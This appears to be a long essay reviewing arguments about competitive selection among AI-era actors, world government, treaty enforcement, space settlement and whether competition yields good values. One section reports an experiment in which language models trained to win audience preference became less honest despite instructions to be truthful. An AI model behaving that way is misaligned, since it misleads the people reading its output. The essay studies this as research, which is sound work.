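*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how people could lose influence even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less need to keep them satisfied, and competition will put pressure on any that still rely on slower and more expensive humans. Losses in one area could worsen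 losses in another, for example if people with less wealth also have less say in politics. Aligned AI would help its owners resist this, but people who owned little would still depend on the goodwill of others. The argument is based on incentives, not on measurements of influence already lost.

### Experiments with competing AI systems

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether AI becomes less honest when it competes for an audience. Two small language models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, played by another language model, said which they preferred and why. The researchers then trained the writing model on the message the majority preferred. In a second version of the training,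 the writing model also learned to predict the audience's reasons.

Training made the models more persuasive. After the second version of the training, they won between 50.5% and 57.5% of contests against the same models before training, depending on the model and the task. The table shows how often a separate language model found various problems in the messages before and after this training.

| Problem | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
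|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9%, 1.3% | 2.3%, 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7%, 7.2% | 5.1%, 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7%, 29.9% | 23.0%, 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7%, 4.8% | 7.8%, 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts | 1.6%, 1.9% | 1.0%, 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. In one sales pitch, the trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. Persuasiveness increased with people as well as simulated audiences. People preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

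But most of the increases were small, and dishonesty and success didn't always increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly more persuasive. After training, Llama's social media posts won more contests and contained less disinformation.

The models also became less honest despite instructions to be truthful. This is partly a failure of alignment, since a reliably aligned system would have obeyed. The important question for owners of aligned AI is how many contests they would lose by being honest. El and Zou didn't test this, because they didn't train a model to be as persuasive as possible while using only true statements. Comparing how often such a model won with how often the others did would show how much of a disadvantage honesty is, if any.

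Competition can also reward cooperation. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had groups of language models play a game in which each could give away some of its resources, and the recipient got twice what the giver lost. Everyone does well if everyone gives, but each player has an incentive to keep what it has. Players could see how others had recently behaved. After each round of play, the richest half survived, and newcomers wrote their strategies after seeing those of the survivors.

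Over ten generations, groups of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored much higher than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which outscored groups of GPT-4o. Results also varied between groups of the same model. Rewarding individual wealth therefore didn't always produce selfishness, at least where players knew one another's reputations. But each group contained only one kind of model, so the experiment doesn't show whether generous systems would survive alongside ruthless ones.

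### The price of a pause

AI companies face a version of this problem when they decide whether to slow down for safety. Suppose one company delays training its next model by six weeks to improve its security, and its rivals don't delay theirs. It might lose customers to them, or gain some who value its caution. The delay may barely slow the field, because the rivals' models would still arrive on time.

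A single delay sets a company back once, but repeated delays keep slowing its growth. If a company stopped growing for six weeks every year, its growth rate would fall by about 12%. By the time an initially equal rival had grown a millionfold, the company would have only about 17% of their combined size. Delaying the training of one model would have a much smaller effect, because the company could keep selling its existing models and doing other research.

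Even if a real company paused and kept its customers, a few weeks of competition couldn't show whether its restraint would survive growth on that scale, or whether rivals would eventually adopt the same limits. A long period of stability might also mislead. By 4500 BC, foragers in southern Scandinavia had lived beside a nearly motionless farming frontier for about 700 years, but most of their way of life was gone within another thousand years or so.

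## Can agreements or a common government stop the selection?

People who want conscious, contented beings to exist in the far future could buy them land, hire guards and leave money in trust. Governments today see no special need to tax investment so that people will enjoy themselves more, and Bostrom asks why that should change. He gives three reasons why private choice might fail to protect eudaemonic agents, even where the law recognises their property.

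Bostrom's first reason for doubting that property law would be enough is theft. Growth-minded agents might seize property in a coup or a series of small raids, or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expects them to lose more than they gain because they would be less productive. Even perfect policing would protect only what somebody already owns, and most resources are in unclaimed space. His second reason is that values change. Property law offers no protection against this, because an owner who comes to care only about growth keeps her property.

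The third problem is free riding. Suppose a million people would each value a lasting population of eudaemonic agents at $10,000, and a fund of $1 billion would secure it. If everyone paid $1,000, each would get something worth ten times that. But if one person's payment raises the chance of success by only a millionth, her expected benefit from paying is one cent, so she spends the money on something else, and so do the others. This problem affects people who want good lives to exist somewhere, whoever provides them. A family that cares only about its own descendants can't rely on others to pay.

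### Changing what competition rewards

Bostrom sees only two remedies: prevent growth-minded agents from arising, or change the conditions of competition so that eudaemonic agents do just as well.

Bostrom suggests that error correction and "safety pacts" could help with prevention. In a safety pact, someone who is about to alter her own mind gives a trusted copy of herself the authority to reverse the change if her earlier self would have rejected it. But the population already includes growth-minded people, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them. So he gives only a supporting role to preventive measures, such as laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

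In Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, a government could ban minds from replacing their own faculties with rented modules, but the economy would lose a great deal of output. Taxing outsourcing and subsidising conscious minds would be more efficient, because outsourcing would continue wherever it brought the largest gains. The policy wouldn't have to favour eudaemonic agents everywhere, because many growth-minded agents would be harmless or useful. The danger comes from those that would reduce the resources available to eudaemonic agents.

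The transfer might not need to be large. Suppose eudaemonic owners and growth-minded owners are equally rich, but the first group's wealth grows at 9% a year and the second group's at 10%. If the government moved 0.5% of the growth-minded owners' wealth to the eudaemonic owners each year, both groups would grow at 9.5% and their shares would stay the same.

This policy would stop selection between a country's citizens, but not between countries. A country that adopted it would fall behind a neighbour that grew at 10%. If the two started with equal wealth, the country with the policy would hold a third of their combined wealth once its neighbour had grown a millionfold, and 3% once its neighbour had grown by a factor of 10^30.

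Bostrom argues that only a singleton could control the process, since it has no competitors to fall behind. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he says it could prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxes and land allocation. It need not resemble a state. A moral code could serve as a singleton if its followers favored one another, because once enough people had adopted it, the rest would gain by joining. Such a code would have less influence over an actor rich enough to do without partners.

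A singleton would have the power to stop selection, but it might not use that power well. Parties, companies and provinces would still compete inside it, and the winners might be those who cared most about power. Bostrom accepts that a singleton would have to keep the results of this competition from overturning its constitution.

Bostrom also considers whether eudaemonic agents could survive a general war over resources. He doubts that they would all fight on one side. Coalitions would compete to recruit both eudaemonic and non-eudaemonic agents, and advanced minds might be able to commit permanently to an alliance by letting others inspect and control their motives. Eudaemonic members of the winning coalition might then be safe forever. But that coalition would be a singleton, and Bostrom would rather create one without a war, which would be destructive and could lead someone to use a weapon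 that kills everyone.

### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi agrees that a world government could stop competitive pressure, but he thinks strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage could too.

Assadi's example of coordination comes from the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people manage shared resources without a state to police them. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots, and each boat moved along one spot every day. As he explains in Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, a podcast interview, the rules were easy to enforce because a fisher who found someone else in his spot had a strong reason to object. States have also coordinated without a world government, for instance to limit chemicals that damage the ozone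 layer.

Actors would find it harder to coordinate on limiting growth than fishers do on limiting their catch, because an actor that broke the agreement might become too strong for the others to punish. A fisher who cheated for one season would not make enough profit to buy the whole bay.

A strong defensive advantage would make coordination unnecessary, because each group could ignore its competitors, as the Andaman Islands' foragers once could. In the interview, Assadi says that any one of the three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future, though it might not. If all three are absent, he sees no way to prevent one. This gives him a lower bound:

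P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Assadi doesn't propose any numbers. The table uses invented ones to show how the bound depends on what a person believes.

| View | No world government | No strong coordination | No strong defensive advantage | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
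| Doubtful about all three | 70% | 80% | 60% | 34% |
| Undecided about each | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Confident only in defence | 90% | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| Fairly confident in each | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.8% |

To get the bound below 1%, a person has to be about 80% confident in each condition or nearly certain of one. Assadi aims to show that dismissing the possibility of an evolutionary future requires this much confidence.

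The probabilities depend on one another. Mistrust that prevented a world government would probably also make strong coordination less likely. But a strong defensive advantage would make the world harder to conquer, so the lack of a world government would be some evidence that defence is strong.

The inequality also assumes that an evolutionary future is certain if all three conditions fail, but growth might end before small disadvantages add up, or the strongest actors might happen to keep much the same values as everyone else. If an evolutionary future followed in only half of those cases, every bound in the table would be half as large. The bounds also apply only if civilisation survives and keeps control of its AI systems. Assadi would reduce them to account for the chance that it doesn't, though reliable alignment removes much of that chance.

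The evidence on whether a world government will form is mixed. Human societies have grown from small bands to superpowers and international organisations, and Bostrom cites this trend to support his view that a singleton will probably form eventually. Assadi replies that no state has ever ruled the whole world. A burst of uneven growth could change that. He notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to perhaps 95%. Weapons might still protect weaker countries. North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output, but its nuclear weapons and artillery make it very dangerous to attack.

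A world government might also collapse. Assadi points out that even one that lasted a million years would cover only a tiny part of the time before Earth becomes uninhabitable. But its collapse may matter less if it first lasts until all reachable resources have owners who can easily defend them, because selection would then be much weaker afterward.

### Why rivals fail to agree

Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon to explain why even rational rivals may fail to coordinate. War destroys things both sides want, so some agreement should always be better for both than fighting.

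Suppose two states dispute resources worth 100. The stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war, which would cost each side 10. Fighting is worth 50 to the stronger state and 30 to the weaker one. Any division that gives the stronger state between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than war.

They may still fight if they have different information. Suppose the stronger state has a secret weapon and knows that its chance of winning is 80%, while the weaker one thinks it is 50%. The stronger state will not accept less than 70, and the weaker one will not give up more than 60. The stronger state could close the gap by revealing the weapon, but then its rival might find a defence against it. Assadi gives the example of the United States, which might make its nuclear forces easier to destroy if it proved that they would survive a first strike. Leaders also find it hard to prove how determined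 they are.

Even if both sides agree on the facts, they may be unable to make binding promises. Suppose they divide the resources 60 to 40, and the larger share raises the stronger state's chance of winning a war to 80%. War would then be worth only 10 to the weaker state, so the stronger one could demand 90. If the weaker state foresees this, it will prefer to fight immediately, while war is still worth 30 to it.

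Unequal growth creates the same problem without any transfer of resources. An actor that reinvests everything will be stronger in ten years, and its rivals can't be sure it will still keep the promises it makes today.

### What AI could change

Better judgement might prevent some failures. Assadi suggests that Germany, Russia and Austria might have avoided the First World War if their leaders had realised it would not stay limited. AI advisers could help leaders foresee such consequences and handle more complicated negotiations.

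AI and cryptography might also help rivals share information safely. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a state might be able to prove how strong it is without exposing its weaknesses. If anyone invents reliable lie detectors, they could show how determined a leader is.

States could make their promises more credible by depositing money that they would lose if they broke an agreement. Researchers have proposed this for climate treaties, and Assadi says the same method could secure peace treaties. But a deposit deters only a state that would lose more than it gained by cheating, so it would do little to deter one that could win control of everything.

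Rivals might instead build machines that enforce their agreements, which Assadi calls "treaty bots". Two countries would have to verify that all the military and law-enforcement AI systems and robots on both sides were aligned with the treaty, according to *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. The essay describes this as possible in principle if researchers learned to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings.

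The Underhanded C Contest, a programming competition, shows why joint construction is risky. Entrants write code that looks harmless to experts but secretly does something else. In 2015 the task was to subvert a system for checking whether objects were nuclear warheads. The winning program made the system accept objects with very little nuclear material as warheads. A state could have used it to get credit for dismantling fake warheads while keeping the real ones. Assadi adds that the trick might not have worked in a programming language that allows mathematical proofs of what a program does, though people could still misunderstand what had been proved.

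Some writers expect advanced AI systems to coordinate almost perfectly, because they could modify themselves to keep promises and show one another their code as proof. Assadi says anyone confident of this could reasonably consider an evolutionary future very unlikely, but he isn't convinced. If future systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be no easier for them to understand or change than our brains are for us. They might choose to become more transparent to help them cooperate, but technology might also make deception easier.

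Reliable alignment answers part of this objection. If engineers can make an AI system pursue any goal its owners choose, two rivals could build one that enforces their treaty. Each would still need to know that the other hadn't secretly built a second set of systems. Inspectors might verify every machine they see and still miss a hidden factory, and a cheating state could use its own loyal AI systems to hide it.

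### Bargains with locusts

An effective treaty could end a negative-sum race. In Dai's game, two players burn half of what they own to compete for a galaxy. If they could agree to divide the galaxy equally, both would keep those resources. But selection could continue after the waste ends, because a party that still grows faster than the others will hold a rising share. To prevent this, the treaty would also have to limit growth or fix each party's share, and the parties that expect to grow fastest have the least reason to accept such terms.

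Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) gives a reason countries might share power over advanced AI. AI could create so much wealth that a guaranteed 80% of it would be much better than an 80% chance of getting it all and a 20% chance of getting nothing. This is true for anyone who values additional wealth less as they get richer. An actor that values each additional unit of wealth equally would find the two options equally good, so it would prefer the guaranteed share only if fighting wasted resources or caused some other loss.

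Some locusts might therefore accept a border to avoid a destructive war. They would still fill their own side as fast as possible, and would respect the border only while crossing it was likely to fail. A locust that valued racing or fighting for its own sake might reject any border, however well both sides could verify it.

Prevention is no more reliable against such locusts than against other growth-minded agents, so the other actors might have to contain them by force. Containment is easier while locusts are weak. If locusts began with 1% of all wealth and everyone else grew a tenth more slowly because of their values, locusts would have only about 4% after growing a millionfold. A coalition with the other 96% could probably still tax them or stop them from expanding.

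The coalition would have its own free-rider problem, because each member would prefer the others to pay for the policing. A member might also protect some locusts in return for their help against its rivals. A singleton could avoid both problems by taxing everyone and forbidding private alliances.

A strong defensive advantage would let actors keep what they have, but it would not stop locusts from taking unclaimed resources. Forethought points out that if stars are easy to defend, the first distribution of stars could last indefinitely. A defensive advantage could therefore stop selection after settlement, but it would also preserve whatever the race for unclaimed resources had produced.

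### The price of suppressing competition

The essay *gradual paths to collective flourishing* describes two opposite dangers. One actor might gain enough power to impose its aims on everyone else, or competition between many actors might erode everything that doesn't help them compete. An authority strong enough to prevent that erosion could end up imposing its own aims on everyone. A world dictatorship would stop selection as well as a democratic world government would, because neither would have external rivals.

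Bostrom lists several ways today's world limits the damage from bad governments. Rivals may overtake or invade a badly run state, its people may emigrate, and new technology may reach it from abroad. Successful neighbours may also inspire reform or revolution. None of this would help people living under a bad singleton.

Stagnation could even make a tyranny more stable. Assadi quotes Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian government could stop making economic and scientific progress without falling behind anyone. Its officials might prefer this, because avoiding all change would be easier than identifying the changes that threatened them. Assadi also cites Hanson's observation that organisms, legal systems, software and firms all seem to decay with age. A world government might decay in the same way, with no competitor to replace it.

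AI could make a government's mistakes permanent. Forethought describes how a dominant power could train an AI system to enforce a constitution, store copies in many places and consult the original whenever later versions changed. Rulers who could design new minds might create citizens who approved of the regime, which would make secret police unnecessary. They could do all this in stages. If they secured their power for ten years, they might use that time to secure it for another twenty, and then another forty.

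These methods would also protect a good constitution, including its errors. People writing a constitution soon after advanced AI arrives might have little time to consider what rights AI systems should have or how to divide the resources of space. Forethought therefore recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every constitution should expire after 19 years. Intelsat, an international project to build a satellite communications network, began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and those agreements took effect four years later.

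Expiry dates would make it easier to correct mistakes, but harder to stop selection permanently. If limits on growth lapsed, selection would start again. Actors who expected to benefit from the lapse could prepare in advance and try to block renewal.

Bostrom thinks a singleton could reduce these dangers by interfering very little in most people's lives. It could allow experiments and intervene only when they threatened its constitution. It could also maintain a variety of societies that learned from one another. This would preserve some of the benefits of competition, as long as no society could turn its success into control over the rest.

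Suppose that only resources controlled by good values count, and that a common government would devote either everything or nothing to those values. Creating one would then be worthwhile only if the chance of the good outcome were higher than the share of wealth that good values would keep without it. If good values start with half of all wealth and reduce growth by a tenth, that share would be about 20% after their rivals had grown a millionfold. If they reduce growth by only 1%, it would be 47%.

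The required chance of a good government would be higher if a bad one would do worse than waste its resources. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* warns that the people most likely to become global dictators are more likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. The case for a common government is therefore strongest if competition puts good values at a large disadvantage and there are good reasons to expect decent rulers.

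### Before anyone leaves

Rivals may have only limited time to agree. Bostrom says that a world government on Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. In the Hear This Idea interview, Assadi likewise notes that a government controlling Earth would not automatically control space. Hanson argued that once enough fast settlers with different aims had spread far enough, nobody could call them back.

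Space settlement could begin soon after AI speeds up economic growth. Forethought estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft at nearly the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it.

Repeated cooperation might slow growth before that point. Forethought suggests that the United States could promise to limit how much new power generation it builds each year. If it kept the promise, China might do the same, and each could watch the other's construction before deciding whether to continue. Leaders would have a reason to cooperate because an economy that doubled every six months could threaten their positions.

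The same approach is less promising for launches to other stars. If one country builds too many power stations, its rival can respond the following year, but the rival cannot overtake probes launched secretly at the highest speed engineering allows. A single violation could permanently change who owns the destinations, so the threat to stop cooperating afterwards would be a weak deterrent.

One country might be able to control access to space before any treaty existed. In a discussion published by Forethought, the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson consider why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could use this lead to lock its rivals out. If it succeeded, it could prevent a race between states, but its own values would largely determine what happened in space.

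A singleton that allowed settlement would still have to keep distant colonies loyal. Bostrom proposes sending only settlers who fundamentally want to obey the singleton's basic laws. One of those laws would require all their descendants to share this desire. The safety checks would become stricter as technology improved, so that the chance of disloyalty approached zero.

The chance that a new colony is disloyal would have to fall faster than the number of colonies rose. If each wave of settlement founds ten times as many colonies as the last, and the chance halves each time, the expected number of disloyal colonies founded in each wave still rises fivefold. To keep the expected total from growing without limit, the chance has to fall more than tenfold with each wave. Disloyal colonies in later waves might matter less, because loyal owners would already hold most of the surrounding stars.

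Bostrom adds that a singleton could postpone settlement until it had reliable methods. Because it would have no rivals, it would lose only the small fraction of galaxies that cosmic expansion carried out of reach during the delay. A coalition could wait that long only if none of its members left early.

### Rivals from elsewhere

Even a government that controlled everyone from Earth might eventually meet another civilisation. Assadi credits the researcher Lukas Finnveden with the point that the same problems will arise whenever civilisations from different planets meet. Assadi sets the issue aside only to keep his paper manageable. The civilisations would need to meet one of his three conditions: a common government, strong coordination or a strong defensive advantage. They might have nothing in common to help them agree.

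Nobody knows whether this will happen, because life may be so rare that no other civilisation is within reach. Forethought puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe at about 50%, even if intelligent life from Earth never did. Bostrom notes that many singletons could exist without competing if they were too far apart to affect one another.

Unclaimed space between two civilisations might not be a serious problem if they started far apart. Suppose they are a billion light-years apart and expand towards each other at nearly the speed of light. If one started a million years after the other, it would claim 499.5 million light-years of the line between them instead of 500 million, a loss of 0.1%. A singleton could also reduce its losses by expanding at full speed while still controlling selection among its own members.

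Contact between civilisations would be more dangerous if attack were easy. A civilisation that had spent billions of years protecting leisure, diversity and moral limits might meet one that had spent the same time preparing for war. If distance gave defenders a strong advantage, the peaceful civilisation could keep its territory and its values. Otherwise, it would be like a country that taxes growth to protect its citizens' values while its neighbour invests everything.

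## Would a future shaped by competition be bad?

Holding competition back is worth the dangers only if competition would lead somewhere worse than people could have chosen. Assadi leaves open whether it would. Some writers think competition deserves more trust, since human love, curiosity and sense of justice evolved among creatures competing to survive.

### Values that came out of competition

In his December 2025 talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values*, Millidge (2026) begins with plankton. There are a great many kinds, even though they live near subsistence in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, where one might expect the best kind to have displaced all the others. They remain diverse because each organism has limited energy, so getting better at one thing makes it worse at another, and because every new species creates openings for others.

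The main process he describes is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type loses its advantage as it becomes common because its rivals adapt to counter it. Suppose locusts spread at a rate of 1.3 − 0.4x, where x is their share of the population, and everyone else spreads at a rate of 1. The locusts gain ground until they reach 75%, where their advantage disappears, so the others keep a quarter. If the locusts' advantage stayed constant, they would eventually take everything. In politics, this process happens when others form an alliance against whoever is about to win.

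Millidge concedes that plankton presumably have no values, so their variety shows only that competition doesn't have to end in uniformity. He argues that human values also came from harsh competition. Ancestors with friends had help when they were in trouble. Play and curiosity led them to explore, while anger and envy made them punish cheats and resist anyone who grew too powerful. Societies later turned these drives into ideas they could teach, such as duty, charity and justice. Many other animals have similar drives, and cooperation has evolved independently many times, so he thinks a society of AI systems might develop something like them.

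Millidge argues that slack, meaning freedom from competitive pressure, mostly produces drift, because most changes away from what works are bad. A population without pressure therefore tends to become less fit and to develop strange traits that nobody values. This challenges the common view, suggested by Hanson's description of the present as a "dream time", that slack lets people pursue impractical values.

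His reply is more convincing for genes than for people. Genes that no longer affect survival change at random, but people can choose how to use spare time and money. Slack may not create good values, but it lets people who already have good values act on them, and aligned AI would make that easier.

### When cooperation pays

Millidge doesn't expect competition to produce cooperative values everywhere. He lists six conditions that favour them, and advanced AI could strengthen some and remove others.

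| Condition | Why it favours cooperative values | What AI might change |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly equal power | A coalition can restrain any one member | One actor might outgrow all the others combined |
| Gains from working together | Partners are worth having | Single-minded systems might have little to trade |
| Cheating is possible, but others can punish it | Honesty and loyalty are useful | Systems might read one another's thoughts, which would make cheating impossible |
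| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | Systems might remember every past dealing |
| Good communication | Rivals can negotiate | Systems might exchange thoughts directly |
| Limited computing power | Simple moral rules save effort | Systems might calculate exactly when betrayal pays |

The fourth condition comes from a standard result in game theory. Suppose two players each get 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 5. If the partner responds by cheating in every later round, cooperating earns more points on average as long as the chance of playing another round is above one half. In a game with only one round, cheating always earns more. Good memories and long lives would therefore encourage AI systems to cooperate, except when a single betrayal could prevent any further rounds.

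Some of these changes could bring cooperation without the values that usually go with it. If nobody could deceive anyone, honesty would no longer be an achievement, although Millidge says such a world might be good. Minds that can't work out the consequences of every theft use a rule against stealing as a shortcut. A mind that could work them out might never steal, but it would have no principle against stealing.

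One critic in the discussion after the talk argued that this matters a great deal, because a real friend cares about you for your own sake, while an ally who is friendly only because it is useful will betray you when it stops being useful. People readily drop habits they adopted only because they worked, just as children stop asking their parents for lifts once they no longer need a ride. Another critic valued corporations for their ability to build reputations and keep agreements, but said a world of nothing but corporations would be dead. A third thought evolution could have given tool-using social animals instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

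The first two objections matter less if AI systems serve people. An AI system that negotiates for its owner can be friendly for purely practical reasons while the owner still loves her friends. The danger is that competition would change what owners care about, or favour owners who care about nobody.

Another critic said that no natural force, including slack and competition, reliably produces goodness. The person who replied, apparently Millidge, largely agreed. He claimed only that competition can produce goodness and has done so among humans, and that cooperation may be a common outcome. He added that this cooperation might not include humans or lead to values we would consider good.

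Someone then objected that competition has produced kindness among humans of similar power, but that our treatment of other species is not encouraging. Much of this was already conceded in the earlier reply, and the condition of roughly equal power also allows for it. Chickens, for example, cannot join a coalition or punish a farmer. People without property might be in a similar position in a world of aligned AI, and so might the AI workers if they were conscious.

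Millidge also suggests that AI systems might merge into larger minds. He thinks such a mind probably wouldn't want only paperclips, because it would have to offer values that new members could share. A commenter pointed out that a merger could instead combine different aims in proportion to bargaining power. A mind that wanted paperclips could absorb a much weaker one that wanted staples by promising to devote 1% of its effort to staples, and both might gain. This kind of cooperation would preserve whatever the powerful already wanted, whether or not it was good.

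### What past progress can tell us

Hanson's optimism depends less on any particular mechanism. Competition has shaped life for about four billion years and brains for at least half a billion, and he thinks the lives of creatures with brains have on average been worth living. He expects competition to keep changing his descendants' values, and he accepts this. For example, they might communicate so much by text that most of them lose interest in music. He wouldn't consider that terrible, and certainly not bad enough to justify giving one AI system control of everything.

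He also asks which values the critics of competition want to preserve. Tastes in songs and clothes have always changed, and few people want to fix them forever. At the other extreme, the wish to have descendants would easily survive competition. Critics such as Alexander want to preserve something between the two, but Hanson says they have not explained what it is or why everyone else should care about it as much as they do.

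Bostrom gives a partial answer, since his main concern is whether anyone will still be conscious and enjoy what they do. Hanson would also regret a future without creatures who value their experiences, but he sees no good reason to think competition is more likely than a single ruling AI to lead to such a future. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what will happen rather than about what would be bad.

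Not everyone agrees that the record so far is good. In *Better Futures*, an essay series partly co-written with Fin Moorhouse, William MacAskill (2025) notes that tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery each year. Their suffering may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Anyone who gives this suffering full weight has less reason to trust a process that has favoured humans so strongly.

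Bostrom argues that even a long record of progress would be little evidence about whether progress was likely. Suppose life died out on 99.9% of the planets where it began, before intelligent life evolved. The people on the remaining planets would all look back on a history in which simple cells developed into intelligent minds, just as they would if life almost always succeeded. They therefore couldn't tell from such a history whether success is normal or extremely rare, although they might be able to by studying more closely how it happened.

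This argument applies only to events that observers needed in order to exist. People could have wondered about their origins without modern medicine or democracy, so the argument doesn't explain why living standards rose so much in the last two centuries. But those gains depended on conditions that could end, such as slow human reproduction. Bostrom says that even if the rise of intelligence was almost inevitable, it might not continue in a good direction.

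He also rejects the idea that the winners of competition deserve what they win. If a plague killed every mammal, it would have proved fitter than the mammals, but nobody would call that outcome good. Hanson's position doesn't depend on that idea, because he points to lives he thinks were worth living, but it does depend on future winners being more like people than like the plague.

### Play and art as proof of ability

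Play and art might survive competition because they show other people what someone can do. Bostrom notes that people in the Pleistocene, long before modern wealth, already did many things with no direct practical use. A common explanation is that these activities display ability in a way that is hard to fake. Similarly, only a healthy peacock can manage the burden of an enormous tail, so peahens that prefer large tails tend to choose healthy mates.

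Suppose convincing an employer of your ability is worth $100. If a capable worker can write a good poem with $20 worth of effort, but an incapable one would need $150 worth, only the capable worker has a reason to write it. Employers can then treat the poem as evidence of ability, even if they have no interest in poetry. Competition would therefore reward people for writing poems, and they would keep writing them.

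Bostrom doubts that this will be enough. Many displays in nature help animals attract mates, which minds that reproduce by copying would not need to do. There may also be easier ways to prove ability. Lenders already look at bank statements more than at designer suits and Rolex watches, and in the future an auditor might inspect a mind directly. If an audit cost the worker $1, she would save $19 by not writing the poem, and an employer would learn just as much.

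Some displays of wealth or courage have little value in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the Pacific Northwest competed by publicly destroying huge amounts of wealth, and young men may join gang fights to prove their courage. Future minds might likewise show off without creating anything we would be glad to preserve. Bostrom compares displays worth preserving to a nightingale's song and the others to a toad's croak.

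These doubts are stronger for copied workers than for human owners. People who still fell in love, made friends and cared about their neighbours' opinions would have reasons to dance and tell jokes, even if their machines proved their abilities in other ways. But if people gained status by outspending their neighbours, they might waste a great deal on displays that nobody enjoyed.

### What a locust world might contain

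Carlsmith asks what would happen if selection kept favouring actors who valued power and growth for their own sake. People usually predict that everything else of value would disappear, and some also fear a great deal of suffering. He thinks either outcome is possible, but suspects that the usual prediction may be too bleak. Much depends on how closely each thing we value is tied to power.

*Better Futures* compares Alice, who loves owning books, with Bob, who buys them only because being well read is useful to him. Both will own some books, but Alice will probably own far more. Similarly, a locust world would contain good things that helped its inhabitants grow, but probably fewer of them than people who cared about them would create.

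**Knowledge** has the strongest connection to power. A locust has to design spaceships and solve new problems, so competition would reward learning. An audience member suggested that locusts might instead spread some simple blight, much as a virus can kill people without understanding anything. Carlsmith agreed this was possible but thought a contest with clever rivals would eventually require intelligence. Even so, selection would favour only useful knowledge, so few locusts would study dead languages unless it helped them grow.

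Nobody knows how much consciousness a locust world would contain, if any, because nobody knows what consciousness depends on. If any mind that can reflect on itself and model the world is conscious, such a world would be full of experience. If consciousness depends on some feature that engineers can remove without making the mind less capable, competition might lead them to remove it, as in Bostrom's story of outsourced minds.

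**Pleasure** has a weaker connection. It might come naturally from getting what one wants, and locusts would often get what they want. But Carlsmith is less hopeful about this, and consciousness alone doesn't make a life pleasant. Selection would favour whatever mixture of pleasure and pain made minds work best, which could be miserable.

Competition might produce beauty by accident. Evolution made gazelles graceful by selecting for speed, and some people think useful things tend to be beautiful. Carlsmith isn't convinced, because he doesn't find missiles especially beautiful and thinks factories look only passable.

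Millidge suggests that love might grow out of the need for allies. Carlsmith sees some hope in this, but points out that people are often unkind to the weak, who have little to offer in return. Love that developed this way might not extend to anyone outside the alliance.

**Diversity** would depend on the kind of competition. Carlsmith says a locust world might be like an ecosystem, where strategies keep changing in response to one another. That would at least be less repetitive than a universe of paperclips. But Hanson expected nearly everyone at the frontier of space settlement to eventually use the same strategy. A race with one measure of success, such as speed, seems more likely to produce uniformity than a contest in which each strategy has its own weakness.

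A locust world might also contain good things that nobody has thought of. Carlsmith doubts this, because any particular good thing is unlikely to appear by chance and would need some connection with power. The theologian Pierre Teilhard de Chardin imagined evolution as leading towards God, which would make goodness and power almost the same. Carlsmith presents this as the extreme version of the hopeful view and does not accept it.

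Another audience member suggested that competition between AI systems might reward those that serve people well, because companies in a market compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith answered that markets respond to what people want only in proportion to what they can pay. An unconscious system that wants staples could trade successfully with another that wants paperclips, and they might build new factories together without benefiting anybody. If conscious people owned 1% of all wealth and every owner spent the same fraction of their wealth, about 1% of spending would go towards what those people wanted.

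Some people would still call that market a success, because they think it is good for any agent to get what it wants. Others would say that satisfying a preference matters only if someone can feel the satisfaction, or that some preferences, such as a wish to hurt people, should not count. Carlsmith compares a locust world to wild nature, which some people admire and others find horrifying. He thinks unlimited competition is likely enough to be very bad that people shouldn't simply let it happen.

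### How much a merely decent future could lose

A competitive future could be full of happy people and still be far worse than the best future possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy, free and at peace, with very little suffering among animals or digital minds. They argue that on most plausible moral views, even this future might fall far short of the best one.

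They measure the value of a future by comparing it with a gamble between the best feasible future, which counts as 100%, and extinction, which counts as zero. A guaranteed future is worth 10% if it is as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. MacAskill believes that a future in which humanity survives is probably worth less than 10% on this scale.

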